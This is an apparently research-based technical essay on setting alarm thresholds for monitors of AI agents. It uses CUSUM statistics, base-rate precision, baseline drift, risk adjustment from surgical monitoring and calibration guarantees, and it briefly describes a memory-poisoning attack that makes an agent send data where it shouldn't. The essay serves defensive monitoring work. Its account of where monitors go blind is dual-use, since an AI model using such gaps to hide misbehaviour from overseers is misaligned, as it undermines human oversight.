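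Thresholds also failed for a detector that reads the text of each step and so has no placeholder problem. Its false-positive rate was 0.1% on familiar domains. When Abbasi and colleagues held a whole domain out of training, that rate rose to as much as 10.6% in some domains, while in banking the detector caught only 34.5% of the attacks. A change in normal behaviour can lower scores as well as raise them, and an operator who watches only for extra false alarms won't notice when scores fall.

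The reversal of rankings may be partly peculiar to AgentDrift. Its sessions are synthetic and its five domains share no tools, which makes the test extreme. A similar test on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real models, didn't consistently reproduce the reversal. But no detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One reason may be that the behavioural detectors relied heavily on the length of tool outputs. Hijacked sessions had shorter outputs than other sessions in AgentDrift, but slightly longer ones in AgentDojo.

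A monitor that needs no training data fared better. AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta, has a language model read the user's request and the agent's actions and judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo, but its false-alarm rate still depended on the work it was monitoring. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck flagged 3.8% of the harmless sessions in AgentDojo and 31.3% of those in AgentDrift. AgentDrift's harmless sessions include many that are hard to tell from attacks, which probably explains part of the gap. Real workloads also differ in how many such sessions they contain.

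### Why most alarms are false when misbehaviour is rare

An operator usually wants to know what share of alarms are real, which is called precision. It depends on the detector's recall, meaning the share of attacked sessions it flags, on its false-positive rate, and on the base rate, the share of sessions under attack:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

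The detector that uses general behaviour and counts of tools has an AUROC of 0.879, but most of its alarms are false when attacks are rare. At the threshold that Abbasi and colleagues fixed in training, its recall is 0.771 and its false-positive rate is 0.192. If 2% of sessions are attacked, 1,000 sessions include 20 attacks. The detector flags about 15 of them (0.771 × 20) and about 188 of the other 980 sessions (0.192 × 980). Its precision is 15.4/(15.4 + 188.2), or 0.076, so about 12 of every 13 alarms are false.

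The same detector looks very different at other base rates:

| Share of sessions attacked | True alarms per 1,000 sessions | False alarms per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 386 | 96 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 77 | 173 | 0.31 |
| 2% | 15 | 188 | 0.076 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 192 | 0.004 |

Most published tests fall near the top of this table. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. If a detector with a precision of 0.8 in such a test is deployed where one session in a thousand is bad, only about one alarm in 250 will be real.

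With a base rate of 2% and the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1.6% for half the alarms to be real. The running example's CUSUM is far above that, with a 19% chance of a false alarm in 200 steps. If 2% of 200-step runs involve misbehaviour, its precision is just under 10% even if it catches every one of them.

Changes in normal behaviour then lower precision that is already poor. The tool-count detector's false-positive rate rose to 65.7% with no tools known. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be only 0.03 even if it flagged every attack. A change in the mix of honest work alone can also change precision. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of the harmless sessions that resemble attacks, so at the same base rate its precision could range from 0.117, if all the honest work is ordinary, to 0.039, if all of it resembles attacks.

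Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, reached a similar result by a different method. In a memory-poisoning attack, someone plants an instruction in an agent's stored memory, and the agent later retrieves it and sends data where it shouldn't. When the agent must call a tool to read its memory, a successful attack leaves a clear trace, a retrieval followed by a send. Leong found that trace in all 289 qualifying successful attacks, so a rule that checked for it would miss very few of them.

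But honest agents also look things up before they send messages. The rule's false-alarm rate is the rate at which they do so, which ranged from 24.7% to 57.6% in an experiment with 13 models and 4,160 sessions. At a base rate of 1%, precision was at most 3.85%. When Leong added a check on the recipient, the combination still flagged 45% of legitimate messages. An earlier version of the paper recommended the rule as a first filter before other checks, but Leong has since withdrawn that advice.

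## Why small harmless shifts multiply false alarms

Suppose users start sending an agent vaguer requests, and its honest scores in the running example move from a mean of 0 to a mean of 0.25. This shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would be hard to see on a plot, but it halves the amount by which a normal step lowers CUSUM's total, from 0.5 to 0.25 on average. When a run of high scores occurs by chance, the total then takes twice as long to fall back, so the next such run often starts with the total well above zero.

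Siegmund's approximation shows what this does to false alarms:

| Mean of honest scores | Average push on the total per step | Mean steps to a false alarm | Chance of a false alarm within 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −0.75 | 9,230 | 2% |
| 0 | −0.5 | 938 | 19% |
| 0.1 | −0.4 | 415 | 38% |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 142 | about 75% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 38 | over 99% |

A shift of 0.25 standard deviations makes false alarms between six and seven times as frequent, and a shift of 0.5 makes them about 25 times as frequent. A vaguer mix of tasks could be enough to cause the smaller shift. Yagubyan's figures implied that such a mix would raise scores from 0.30 to 0.38, which would be 0.27 standard deviations if those scores had a standard deviation of 0.3.

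Harmless downward shifts also delay the detection of misbehaviour, though people are unlikely to complain about them. When the mean falls to −0.25, false alarms almost disappear, but misbehaviour that adds one standard deviation takes about 17 steps to detect instead of 10.

### What the total means when the baseline is wrong

With a correct baseline, a total of 5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e^5, or about 148, but this no longer holds when the honest mean moves. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) proves that any rule of this kind, whatever points it awards, is an exact CUSUM for one change and no other. If the honest mean is 0.25, subtracting 0.5 from every score gives the CUSUM for a change from 0.25 to 0.75, and each point of the total is worth half as much evidence as before. A total of 5 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e^2.5, or about 12, so the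 operator is acting on much weaker evidence than intended. At an honest mean of 0.5, the total provides no evidence.

Zhou and colleagues studied counters used to detect when an agent's stored shortcuts for skipping reasoning steps have gone out of date. They worked out how long such a counter takes to react to a change it wasn't designed for, and the mathematics is the same if the change is harmless. The time depends on A, the mean time to a false alarm that the designer calculated. If the counter's total rises on average after the change, the time to an alarm is proportional to log A. If the total neither rises nor falls on average, the time grows with the square of log A. If it still falls, but less steeply than the designer assumed, the time grows as a power of A.

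The proof assumes independent outcomes and bounded scores. Normal scores aren't bounded, but Siegmund's formula has the same three cases. With a slack of 0.5 and a harmless shift of m, the real time between false alarms grows roughly as the designed time raised to the power 1 − 2m. At m = 0.25 this is the square root, so an operator who wants to double the real time has to quadruple the designed time.

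A harmless shift therefore increases the false alarm rate by the largest factor in the strictest alarms. A threshold of about 9.7 keeps the chance of a false alarm in 1,000 steps to 1%. A harmless shift of 0.25 raises that chance to 43% and cuts the average run length from about 100,000 steps to about 1,800, a factor of nearly 60. The same shift cut the average run length by a factor of between six and seven when the threshold was 5.

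### A wider spread of scores

A small shift in the mean barely changes the false-alarm rate of the single-step chi-square detector. When set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector fires if a score is more than 2.58 standard deviations above or below the normal mean. If the mean for honest behaviour rises by 0.25 standard deviations, high scores cross the limit about twice as often, but low scores cross it about half as often, so the false-alarm rate rises only to 1.2%.

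If a model update raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 1.4, the variance roughly doubles. The limit of 2.58 is then only 1.82 of the new standard deviations from the mean, and the false-alarm rate rises to 6.9%.

It is tempting to conclude that CUSUM is fragile to the mean and chi-square to the variance. But CUSUM is fragile to both, as a comparison from the same starting point shows:

| Change in honest scores | CUSUM: mean steps to a false alarm | Single-step chi-square: mean steps to a false alarm |
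|---|---|---|
| None | 938 | 938 |
| Mean up by 0.1 | 415 | about 890 |
| Mean up by 0.25 | 142 | about 680 |
| Mean up by 0.5 | 38 | about 350 |
| Variance doubled | about 94 | about 48 |

Doubling the variance makes CUSUM's false alarms ten times as frequent, a larger increase than a mean shift of 0.25 causes. It makes chi-square's false alarms nearly 20 times as frequent. Chi-square is less affected by shifts in the mean, but this is not much of an advantage, because the same insensitivity means it takes 87 steps to detect misbehaviour that shifts the mean by one standard deviation.

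Giving the chi-square detector a memory doesn't help. Over a 20-step window, a 1% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of 37.57. Squared normal scores average 1, so their sum over the window averages 20. If the variance doubles, the sum averages 40, and about 54% of windows exceed the threshold. A mean shift of 0.25 raises that share only to 1.8%. Accumulation multiplies the effect of any lasting change in the quantity being summed, which is the score for CUSUM and the squared score for the windowed detector.

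### Baselines estimated from too little data

The baseline can also be wrong from the start, because the operator estimates it from a limited number of calibration steps. The average of 50 independent scores typically misses the true mean by about 0.14 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that much, every honest score looks 0.14 too high, and the run length is about 300 steps instead of 938. If the estimate is too high by the same amount, the run length is about 3,300 steps. About one operator in three will get a run length outside that range.

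| Independent calibration steps | Typical error in the mean | Real run length, for an error of that size either way |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 300 to 3,300 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 520 to 1,740 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 720 to 1,230 |

These figures assume the operator knows the standard deviation. An estimate from 50 scores is typically off by about 10%. If the true value is 10% higher than the estimate, that error alone reduces the run length to about 420.

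Zhou and colleagues calculated the same kind of failure for agent memories. They considered a test with a stated 5% chance of approving a stored shortcut that only just breaks even. The test requires the agent's accuracy without the shortcut. If it uses an estimate from 20 runs instead of the true accuracy, the chance of wrongly approving the shortcut can be 34%. The chance is 25% with 100 runs and still 8% with 1,000.

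*An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart* (Tran, 2026) reports a more reassuring result, in which 100 calibration samples were enough to keep the bias in the run length near 1%. But this bias is an average over all the baselines an operator might have drawn, so overestimates can cancel underestimates. Tran also studied short production runs and cut each one off at the planned number of inspections, which limits how far a run length can stray.

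*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) offers a remedy for operators who have only one baseline. Its example is a CUSUM with a threshold of 2.84, which would average 100 steps between false alarms if the normal mean were known. When the mean was estimated, the run length varied substantially between baselines, even after 1,000 calibration observations.

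Gandy and Kvaløy therefore add a safety margin to the threshold. They calculate it by bootstrapping, which means drawing many artificial data sets at random from the calibration data. For each artificial data set, they calculate the threshold an operator would choose from that data set alone and the threshold the operator would need, given that the scores really come from the original data. The shortfall is the amount by which the chosen threshold falls below the needed one. They make the margin large enough to cover the shortfall in, say, 90% of the artificial data sets. About nine in ten operators who follow this procedure will then get false alarms no more often than they intended.

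In the running example with 50 calibration steps and a known standard deviation, a 90% guarantee of at least 938 steps requires a threshold of about 7.1 instead of 5. Detecting a rise of one standard deviation then takes about 15 steps instead of 10, if the baseline is accurate. With 1,000 calibration steps, a threshold of about 5.4 is enough. More calibration data therefore allows faster detection and makes the false-alarm rate more reliable.

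### Whose average?

Statisticians disagree about whether the operator should want this guarantee. The older approach sets the threshold so that the run length is right on average across all the baselines that calibration might have produced. Gandy and Kvaløy say that this correction "actually goes in the wrong direction". In the running example, an operator with 50 calibration steps may have a run length of 300 or one of 3,300. The few very long run lengths pull the average well above 938. The correction lowers the threshold to bring the average back down, so operators who already had too many false alarms get even more.

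*Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior* (Knoth, 2021) points to a problem in published figures for a chart that monitors the spread of measurements. Every version of the chart had the same average run length before a false alarm. The version calibrated on only ten samples detected a 20% rise in the standard deviation after 13.1 samples, while the version given the true standard deviation took 22.6. The first version was faster because the correction used to equalise the average run lengths had tightened its limits. The tighter limits also raised the chance of early false alarms, which the average concealed.

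Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, defend the use of average run length for one type of chart, the self-starting CUSUM. This chart updates its estimates of the mean and standard deviation with every new observation and converts each observation into an exact standard normal score. It collects new warm-up data after each alarm, so a bad baseline lasts for only one run, and over many runs the average run length is exactly the intended one. Critics had calculated the run length that follows from a particular warm-up sample, found that it varied a lot between samples, and called this a defect. Lombard and Hawkins reply that those calculations apply to someone who reuses the same warm-up data after every alarm, which the method forbids.

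Both sides are right about the procedure they describe, so the answer depends on what the operator does after an alarm. Someone who monitors AI agents will usually calibrate once and apply the same baseline to thousands of runs. An unlucky baseline then produces too many false alarms across all of them, so this operator needs a guarantee for the particular alarm in use rather than an average across operators. A self-starting chart would need new trustworthy steps after every alarm, when the operator has reason to doubt the agent. Its exact result also requires normally distributed scores.

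Knoth rejects both criteria. Knoth considers the guarantee too conservative, because it widens the limits and delays detection, and hard to explain to the people who use the charts. Knoth proposes fixing the probability of a false alarm within the number of points the operator plans to plot, for instance 25% within 1,000 points. This suits agents, whose runs usually have a rough maximum length, and a manager can understand a target such as "at most 5% of honest 200-step runs raise an alarm". But Knoth still averages over the calibration data, so an operator with an unlucky baseline can miss the target by a wide margin. An operator can combine the guarantee with Knoth's target, since Gandy and Kvaløy's bootstrap works for a false-alarm probability over a fixed period as well as for an average run length.

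However, the guarantee covers only errors in estimating a fixed baseline. Lombard and Hawkins note that operators using bootstrap thresholds have to generate new ones after any permanent shift in the normal mean or variance.

### Scores that come in streaks

Correlation between steps can multiply false alarms without changing the mean or the spread of individual scores. In the simplest model, a first-order process, each score's deviation from the mean is r times the previous deviation plus fresh noise. Over a long stretch, the variance of the scores' sum is larger than it would be for independent scores by a factor of

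(1 + r) / (1 − r)

This factor is 1.5 for r = 0.2, 2 for r = 1/3 and 3 for r = 0.5. CUSUM works on sums, so a correlation of one third should affect it about as much as doubling the variance, which cut the run length from 938 to about 94. The comparison is rough because the formula describes long stretches, and a CUSUM can fire within a short one.

Mousavi and Reynolds (2008), in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, computed run lengths for a case close to agent monitoring, in which every item gets a flag or no flag. Normal items get a flag 1% of the time, and the CUSUM is set to detect a rise to 2.5%. They kept the 1% fixed and varied only the correlation between one item and the next:

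| Correlation between neighbouring items | Chance that a flag follows a flag | Mean items to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 29,249 |
| 0.05 | 6% | 18,465 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 12,661 |
| 0.2 | 21% | 6,988 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 2,271 |

A correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the false alarms, but an operator who checked the share of flagged steps every week would see a steady 1%.

Mulder, Morris and Martin (2003), in *Computation of the Performance of Shewhart Control Charts*, calculated how correlation affects a chart without memory, which judges each observation alone and fires when one falls outside three standard deviations. The chart's mean time to a false alarm gets longer as the correlation rises, because the observations beyond the limit bunch together. At a correlation of 0.5, keeping the mean time unchanged only requires moving the limit from 3.00 to 2.98. Correlation between steps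 is therefore mainly a problem for alarms that accumulate evidence, which are the ones an operator needs when the evidence is weak.

*Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) explains the two usual ways to handle dependence between scores. One is to model the dependence, predict each score from the ones before it, and run the alarm on the prediction errors. If the model is right, these errors are uncorrelated and the standard thresholds apply. But the prediction soon adapts to the misbehaviour. In a first-order process with r = 0.5, a lasting rise of 1 in the scores raises the first prediction error by 1 and every later one by only 0.5.

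Chin and Apley (2008), in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*, show that correlation between observations can greatly delay detection. They compared optimised moving-average charts, all with about 500 observations between false alarms. A lasting shift that took 5.45 observations to detect in independent data took about 130 when the correlation was 0.9. They also warn that charts based on prediction errors often depend heavily on the model being correct.

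The alternative is to keep the original scores and adjust the threshold. Lee, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Monitoring autocorrelated processes using a distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart*, estimate the long-run variance from training data as the sum of the covariances at all lags, so the operator needn't assume a first-order process. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) uses a block bootstrap instead of a model. It resamples whole stretches of consecutive observations, which keeps the dependence within each stretch, and adjusts the threshold until the resampled series give the intended run length. Setting the threshold from the highest total in each complete calibration run also works, because each run keeps its dependence.

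All of these methods measure the correlation during calibration and assume it stays the same. A new tool that returns long results in several pages could make neighbouring steps more alike, which would make the threshold out of date without changing the mean or standard deviation of the scores. Correlation also makes the calibration data less informative. At r = 0.5, 50 steps estimate the mean about as precisely as 17 independent ones.

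### Two regimes and one threshold

Real deployments mix these situations. Suppose an agent spends half its time on routine tickets, where scores for honest behaviour average 0, and half on open-ended research, where they average 0.5. The agent does each kind of work for a long time before switching, and the threshold stays at 5.

The mean time to a false alarm is 938 steps on routine tasks and 38 steps on research tasks. Every 1,000 steps therefore produce about 1.1 false alarms on routine tasks and about 26.3 on research tasks. An even mix of the two averages these rates, producing about 13.7 false alarms per 1,000 steps, or one every 73 steps. Averaging the two times instead gives 488 steps, which is how long the first false alarm takes on average if the agent starts in a random regime and never leaves it. About 96% of the false alarms in the mix come from research tasks, so reviewers may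 well learn to ignore alarms from that half of the work.

Even when research takes up only a tenth of the steps, it causes most of the false alarms. They occur about once every 280 steps, more than three times as often as the design allows.

The operator could calibrate on both kinds of work together. The pooled baseline has a mean of 0.25 and a slightly larger standard deviation, and false alarms across both kinds of work become less frequent, at about one every 340 steps. But the pooled threshold is still too low for research, where false alarms come every 170 steps or so. It is too high for routine tickets, where false alarms come only once in more than 13,000 steps but detecting a rise of one original standard deviation now takes about 18 steps.

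This suggests that one fixed threshold can't hold a stated false-alarm rate across regimes. Mathematically, the rate depends on the whole distribution of honest scores, including their mean, spread and correlation, as well as on the threshold. This matters in practice only if the dependence is steep, because nobody would mind a move from 1% to 1.1%. The tables above show that it is steep for accumulating alarms but not for a single-step detector facing a small shift in the mean.

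The argument also assumes that the monitor's scores for honest behaviour differ enough between regimes to matter. This empirical premise is the one most open to challenge. The argument wouldn't apply to a monitor whose scores didn't depend on the type of task, however much the agent's behaviour varied. The monitors tested so far don't seem to be like this. The false-alarm rate of Dubey's monitor rose far above its target after a change of model, and AlignmentCheck's differed about eightfold between two datasets. But few studies report how far honest scores move in standard deviations, which an operator would need for these calculations.

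Finally, the operator must either care about the false-alarm rate in each regime or not know how much time the agent will spend in each. An operator who knows the split is half and half and cares only about the total number of false alarms can solve for a single threshold that gives the right total until the split changes.

If all of this holds, a fixed threshold can match the stated false-alarm rate in one regime but not in another where the rate differs. The threshold may still keep the rate below a stated limit in every regime, which is usually what the operator wants.

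### Can the operator simply raise the threshold?

Often, yes. If the noisiest regime is known and its honest mean is well below the slack, a higher threshold works at a tolerable price. The table shows the threshold that gives at least 938 steps between false alarms in the noisier regime, and how long it then takes to detect a rise of one standard deviation in the quiet one:

| Honest mean in the noisier regime | Threshold needed | Mean steps to detect misbehaviour in the quiet regime |
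|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 8.5 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 29.5 | 59 |
| 0.6 | 98 | 196 |

For a shift of 0.25, seven extra steps of delay is reasonable, and an operator with long runs might make no further changes. The added delay rises sharply once the honest mean reaches the slack, because an extra unit of threshold then no longer multiplies the time between false alarms. Above the slack, that time grows only linearly with the threshold, since honest behaviour itself pushes the total upwards. A detection time of 196 steps is too long for an agent whose runs last 50 steps.

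Raising both the slack and the threshold adds less detection delay than raising the threshold alone. If honest behaviour has a mean of 0.5 in the noisier regime, a slack of 0.75 and a threshold of 8.5 restore the average of 938 steps between false alarms and detect the same misbehaviour in the quiet regime in about 31 steps, instead of 59. No other slack does noticeably better. The delay is still three times the original, and it applies to every routine ticket because the alarm must also tolerate research tasks.

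Raising the threshold also works only if the operator has already seen the noisiest regime. A threshold raised to suit last month's work will not prevent false alarms after a model update that moves the mean further than any shift in the calibration runs.

No choice of threshold or slack can separate misbehaviour from honest work that produces the same scores. If misbehaviour raises an agent's average score by 0.5 on a routine ticket, its scores have the same distribution as those of an honest agent doing research. A rule that uses only the scores cannot distinguish the two, so if honest research triggers an alarm every 938 steps on average, catching the misbehaving agent will also take about 938 steps on average.

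## Setting thresholds separately for each task, tool set and model

An honest agent doing research and a misbehaving agent on a routine ticket can produce identical scores, but the operator usually knows which agent has the research task. An alarm can therefore predict an honest agent's score from the context the monitor can observe (the task type, prompt, available tools, model version and settings) instead of comparing every score with one baseline. It then accumulates only the difference between the actual and predicted scores.

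In the running example, honest scores average 0 on routine tickets and 0.5 on research. Subtracting each kind of work's average from its scores gives both a mean of 0. A threshold of 5 then gives 938 steps between false alarms in each. Misbehaviour that adds one standard deviation takes about 10 steps to detect, compared with about 31 under the best single rule for both kinds of work.

### Surgeons with harder patients

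Hospitals had the same problem when they began to monitor surgeons. A surgeon who takes the most dangerous cases will lose more patients than an equally skilled colleague, and an ordinary CUSUM on deaths may raise an alarm for that reason alone. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adjusts for this by weighting each death by the patient's risk before the operation.

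The study used records of 6,994 heart operations at a British centre between 1992 and 1998. Of these patients, 461 died within 30 days of surgery. A model fitted to the first two years of data predicted each patient's risk of death from the Parsonnet score, which combines age, diabetes, kidney function and other factors. Predicted risks ranged from 2.5% to 86%.

Their chart tests whether a surgeon's patients have R times the predicted odds of dying, and they set R to 2. For a patient with predicted risk p, the chart adds

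log(R / (1 − p + Rp)) if the patient dies, and

log(1 / (1 − p + Rp)) if the patient survives.

Both are log-likelihood ratios, as in the ordinary CUSUM, and the total has the usual floor at zero. The weights need no separate slack:

| Parsonnet score | Predicted risk | Weight of a death | Weight of a survival | Average weight if the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.67 | −0.024 | −0.007 |
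| 50 | 54% | 0.26 | −0.43 | −0.057 |

The death of a low-risk patient raises the total more than twice as much as the death of a high-risk one, and the survival of a high-risk patient lowers it far more than the survival of a low-risk one. The average weight is negative at every level of risk, so a higher-risk mix of patients doesn't push the total up.

Suppose a surgeon's patients all have a 15% risk of death. A CUSUM based on the centre's overall death rate of 6.6% would gain 0.04 per operation on average, and would eventually raise an alarm even if the surgeon performed exactly as predicted. A risk-adjusted CUSUM would lose 0.04 per operation on average.

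The real charts differed in the same way. Only 2.5% of the trainee surgeons' patients died, and the ordinary CUSUM signalled an improvement in March 1995. Risk adjustment removed that signal, because the trainees had easier patients and were doing as well as expected with them. For one experienced surgeon, the ordinary chart signalled a rise in deaths just before the end of 1994, and risk adjustment removed that signal too.

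Steiner and colleagues also tried a simpler adjustment, which subtracts the predicted risk, p, from each outcome, so that a death adds 1 − p and a survival subtracts p. They set both charts to average 9,600 patients between false alarms. When the odds of death doubled, the chart with likelihood weights took 215 patients to signal and the chart with simple subtraction took 485. An operator who only subtracts a predicted score may also detect changes more slowly.

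Risk adjustment doesn't keep the false-alarm rate completely constant, though. *Dynamic Probability Control Limits for Risk-Adjusted Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts* (2015) found that, with a fixed threshold, the average run length still varied considerably between groups of patients with different risks. Its method instead recomputes the threshold after every patient by simulating surgeons who perform as predicted on the same sequence of patients. The threshold is set so that a constant share of the simulated surgeons with no alarm so far get one at the current patient. The method doesn't assume anything about which patients will come next. Errors in the predicted risks still affect the result, but less than they do with a fixed threshold.

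### The same adjustment for an agent

If a monitor only marks each step as flagged or unflagged, the surgical formula works unchanged, with a flag in place of a death. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of honest steps on routine tickets and 20% on research, and the alarm is set to detect a doubling of the odds of a flag. On a routine ticket, a flagged step adds 0.68 to the running total and an unflagged step subtracts 0.01. On research, a flagged step adds 0.51 and an unflagged step subtracts 0.18.

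For numerical scores that follow a bell curve, the likelihood weight of a score x is

(δ/σ²) × (x − μ − δ/2)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of honest scores in that context, and δ is the rise worth detecting. With μ = 0, σ = 1 and δ = 1, this is the familiar x − 0.5. In other contexts the same score counts for less:

| Context | Honest mean | Standard deviation | Weight of a score of 2 |
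|---|---|---|---|
| Routine ticket | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Research | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Research with unreliable tools | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Doubling the variance cut the plain CUSUM's run length from 938 steps to about 94. With weights that divide by the variance and the same threshold of 5, the noisy context has a run length of about 1,300 steps. A rise of one point then takes about 19 steps to detect instead of 10, because each step provides weaker evidence.

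In the closest test on agents, Dubey recalibrated a monitor after the model changed, giving each model a separate baseline but making no prediction from the task.

### Change that the context doesn't explain

A rise in the average score can come from a different mix of work or from different behaviour on the same work. In the example built on Yagubyan's figures, a shift toward vaguer tasks raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.38. The average would also be 0.38 if the mix stayed the same and scores on structured tasks rose from 0.28 to 0.37, so an operator who looked only at the overall average couldn't tell the two cases apart. Subtracting a separate baseline for each type of task leaves zero in the first case and 0.09 per structured task in the second.

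The remaining difference may have a cause other than misbehaviour. The provider may have updated the model without announcing it, or users may have started making requests that the task labels don't distinguish. Steiner and colleagues had the same problem, since the Parsonnet score leaves out lung disease and how difficult the coronary arteries are to operate on. They wanted an independent clinician to examine the deaths behind every signal, and wanted new risk factors added to the risk model where those explained a consistent difference.

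Comparing runs can narrow down the cause. If one run's leftover scores climb while hundreds of others stay flat, the cause probably lies in that run. An unannounced update would raise the scores of many runs on the same day. Averaging over 1,000 independent steps makes a shared rise of 0.25 standard deviations obvious, and most companies' agents would take that many steps within a day. But a new model version could also be misbehaving in every run, so a simultaneous rise calls for investigation and doesn't by itself justify resetting the baseline.

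A baseline can also be too high, which slows the alarm without anyone noticing. Steiner and colleagues ran a second CUSUM to detect fewer deaths than predicted, and treated its signal as a reason to re-estimate the risks. An agent's operator could use the same chart to detect that scores for honest behaviour have fallen.

### One number from each healthy run

The weights above assume a bell curve and independent steps. A threshold set from the highest total in each healthy run needs neither assumption, because an alarm fires during a run exactly when that run's highest total exceeds the threshold.

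Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, prove what this procedure guarantees. Suppose that more than 5% of honest runs would exceed some threshold. The chance that 59 independent honest runs all stay below it is then less than 0.95^59, or 4.8%. An operator who sets the threshold at the highest total seen in 59 healthy runs can therefore be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% per run. In general, for a rate of at most α with confidence 1 − δ, the number of healthy runs must be at least

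n = log δ / log(1 − α)

which is 299 for a 1% rate with the same confidence. With fewer runs, the method returns an infinite threshold and the alarm never fires. That keeps the false-alarm promise, but an operator who doesn't check may believe that a silent monitor is a working one.

With more runs, some of the calibration totals can exceed the threshold. For 200-step runs in the running example, the figures are roughly these:

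| Healthy runs | Calibration runs allowed above the threshold | Average real false-alarm rate | Mean steps to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.7% | 16 |
| 93 | 1 | 2.1% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% | 14 |

An operator who knew the score distribution exactly could use the full 5% and would need about 13 steps. Having only 59 runs therefore adds about three steps of delay, which seems acceptable in return for dropping the assumptions about dependence and shape.

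Many published monitors offer a weaker guarantee, which limits the false-alarm rate only on average over the calibration sets that might have been drawn. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor to predict the failure of agent runs on four benchmarks and set its thresholds on successful runs, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. The monitor caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark, but its 10% limit holds only on average. For an average limit of 5%, 19 calibration runs are enough. However, an operator who sets the threshold at the highest total from 19 runs still has a 38% chance of a real false-alarm rate above 5%, and a 14% chance of one above 10%. An operator who will use one threshold for thousands of runs should calibrate on 59 runs instead, which reduces the chance of a real rate above 5% to about 5%.

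### How E-valuator performed

The threshold rule works with any running score, but some scores detect more unsuccessful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues compute their score from the output of a verifier, a model that rates each of an agent's actions. At each step, they estimate how many times more likely the ratings so far are in unsuccessful runs than in successful ones. They learn this ratio by logistic regression on half the calibration runs and use the other half to set the threshold.

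They tested it on six sets of mathematics and general questions, with two tool-using agents and Claude Sonnet 4 as a step-by-step reasoner. The false-alarm rate stayed below the chosen limit on all six. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, the results with a limit of 40% were:

| Method | Successful runs wrongly stopped | Unsuccessful runs caught |
|---|---|---|
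| Raw verifier rating | 60% | 84% |
| Verifier rating with the per-run threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Using the raw rating broke the limit. Setting the threshold from run maxima kept within the limit but reduced detection, and the likelihood ratio recovered most of that loss. On a mathematics set with a limit of 30%, E-valuator stopped unsuccessful runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives.

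These limits are much looser than an operator could accept for a security alarm. To meet an overall limit of 5%, Sadhuka and colleagues would split it into a 4.5% rate and a 0.5% chance that the true rate is higher, which takes 116 healthy runs for the threshold alone. A 1% limit takes 765. Their test runs came from the same question sets as the calibration runs, so the experiments show that the guarantee works when its premise holds, but not what happens when tasks change.

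These experiments also count a run as normal if it ended with the right answer, but an operator worried about sabotage needs runs free of misbehaviour. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful customer-service runs against five rules on tool use and found violations in 21 of them, or 8%. If an operator drew 59 calibration runs from a pool like that, the chance that none contained a violation would be less than 1%. If violations also produce high scores, the threshold would be too high to catch some of the misbehaviour it should.

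### The cost of separate contexts

A threshold for each context needs its own 59 or 299 runs. Five types of task, three tool sets and two models make 30 contexts:

| Contexts | Runs for at most 5% false alarms | Runs for at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 299 |
| 5 | 295 | 1,495 |
| 30 | 1,770 | 8,970 |
| 30, with 95% confidence in all of them together | 3,750 | 19,110 |

The last row is larger because 95% confidence in each of 30 thresholds still allows one or two of them to be wrong.

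Time may be a tighter limit than cost. An operator with 200 healthy runs a day, spread evenly over 30 contexts, needs nine days to collect 59 runs in each context and 45 days to collect the 299 needed for the 1% thresholds. If the model changes every month, those thresholds are never ready. Someone also has to confirm that all those runs are honest.

Estimating a separate mean and standard deviation for each context and sharing one threshold needs fewer runs than setting a threshold for each context. Every step helps to estimate the mean, so ten runs of 50 steps can estimate it fairly well, although correlated steps provide less information than independent ones and the remaining error still affects the alarm's run length. The operator then standardises the scores in each context and sets the threshold from the maxima of 59 further runs, drawn from all contexts in their usual proportions.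 This works in every context only if the standardised scores have similar distributions, including in the tails, and similar correlation from step to step. The operator can test this by comparing the maxima between contexts, but ten runs per context will reveal only large differences.

Without that similarity, the shared guarantee covers only the overall average. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) give a bound of α/s on the false-alarm rate in a context that makes up a share s of the runs, where α is the overall rate. An overall false-alarm rate of 5% could therefore hide a rate of 50% in a context that makes up a tenth of the runs.

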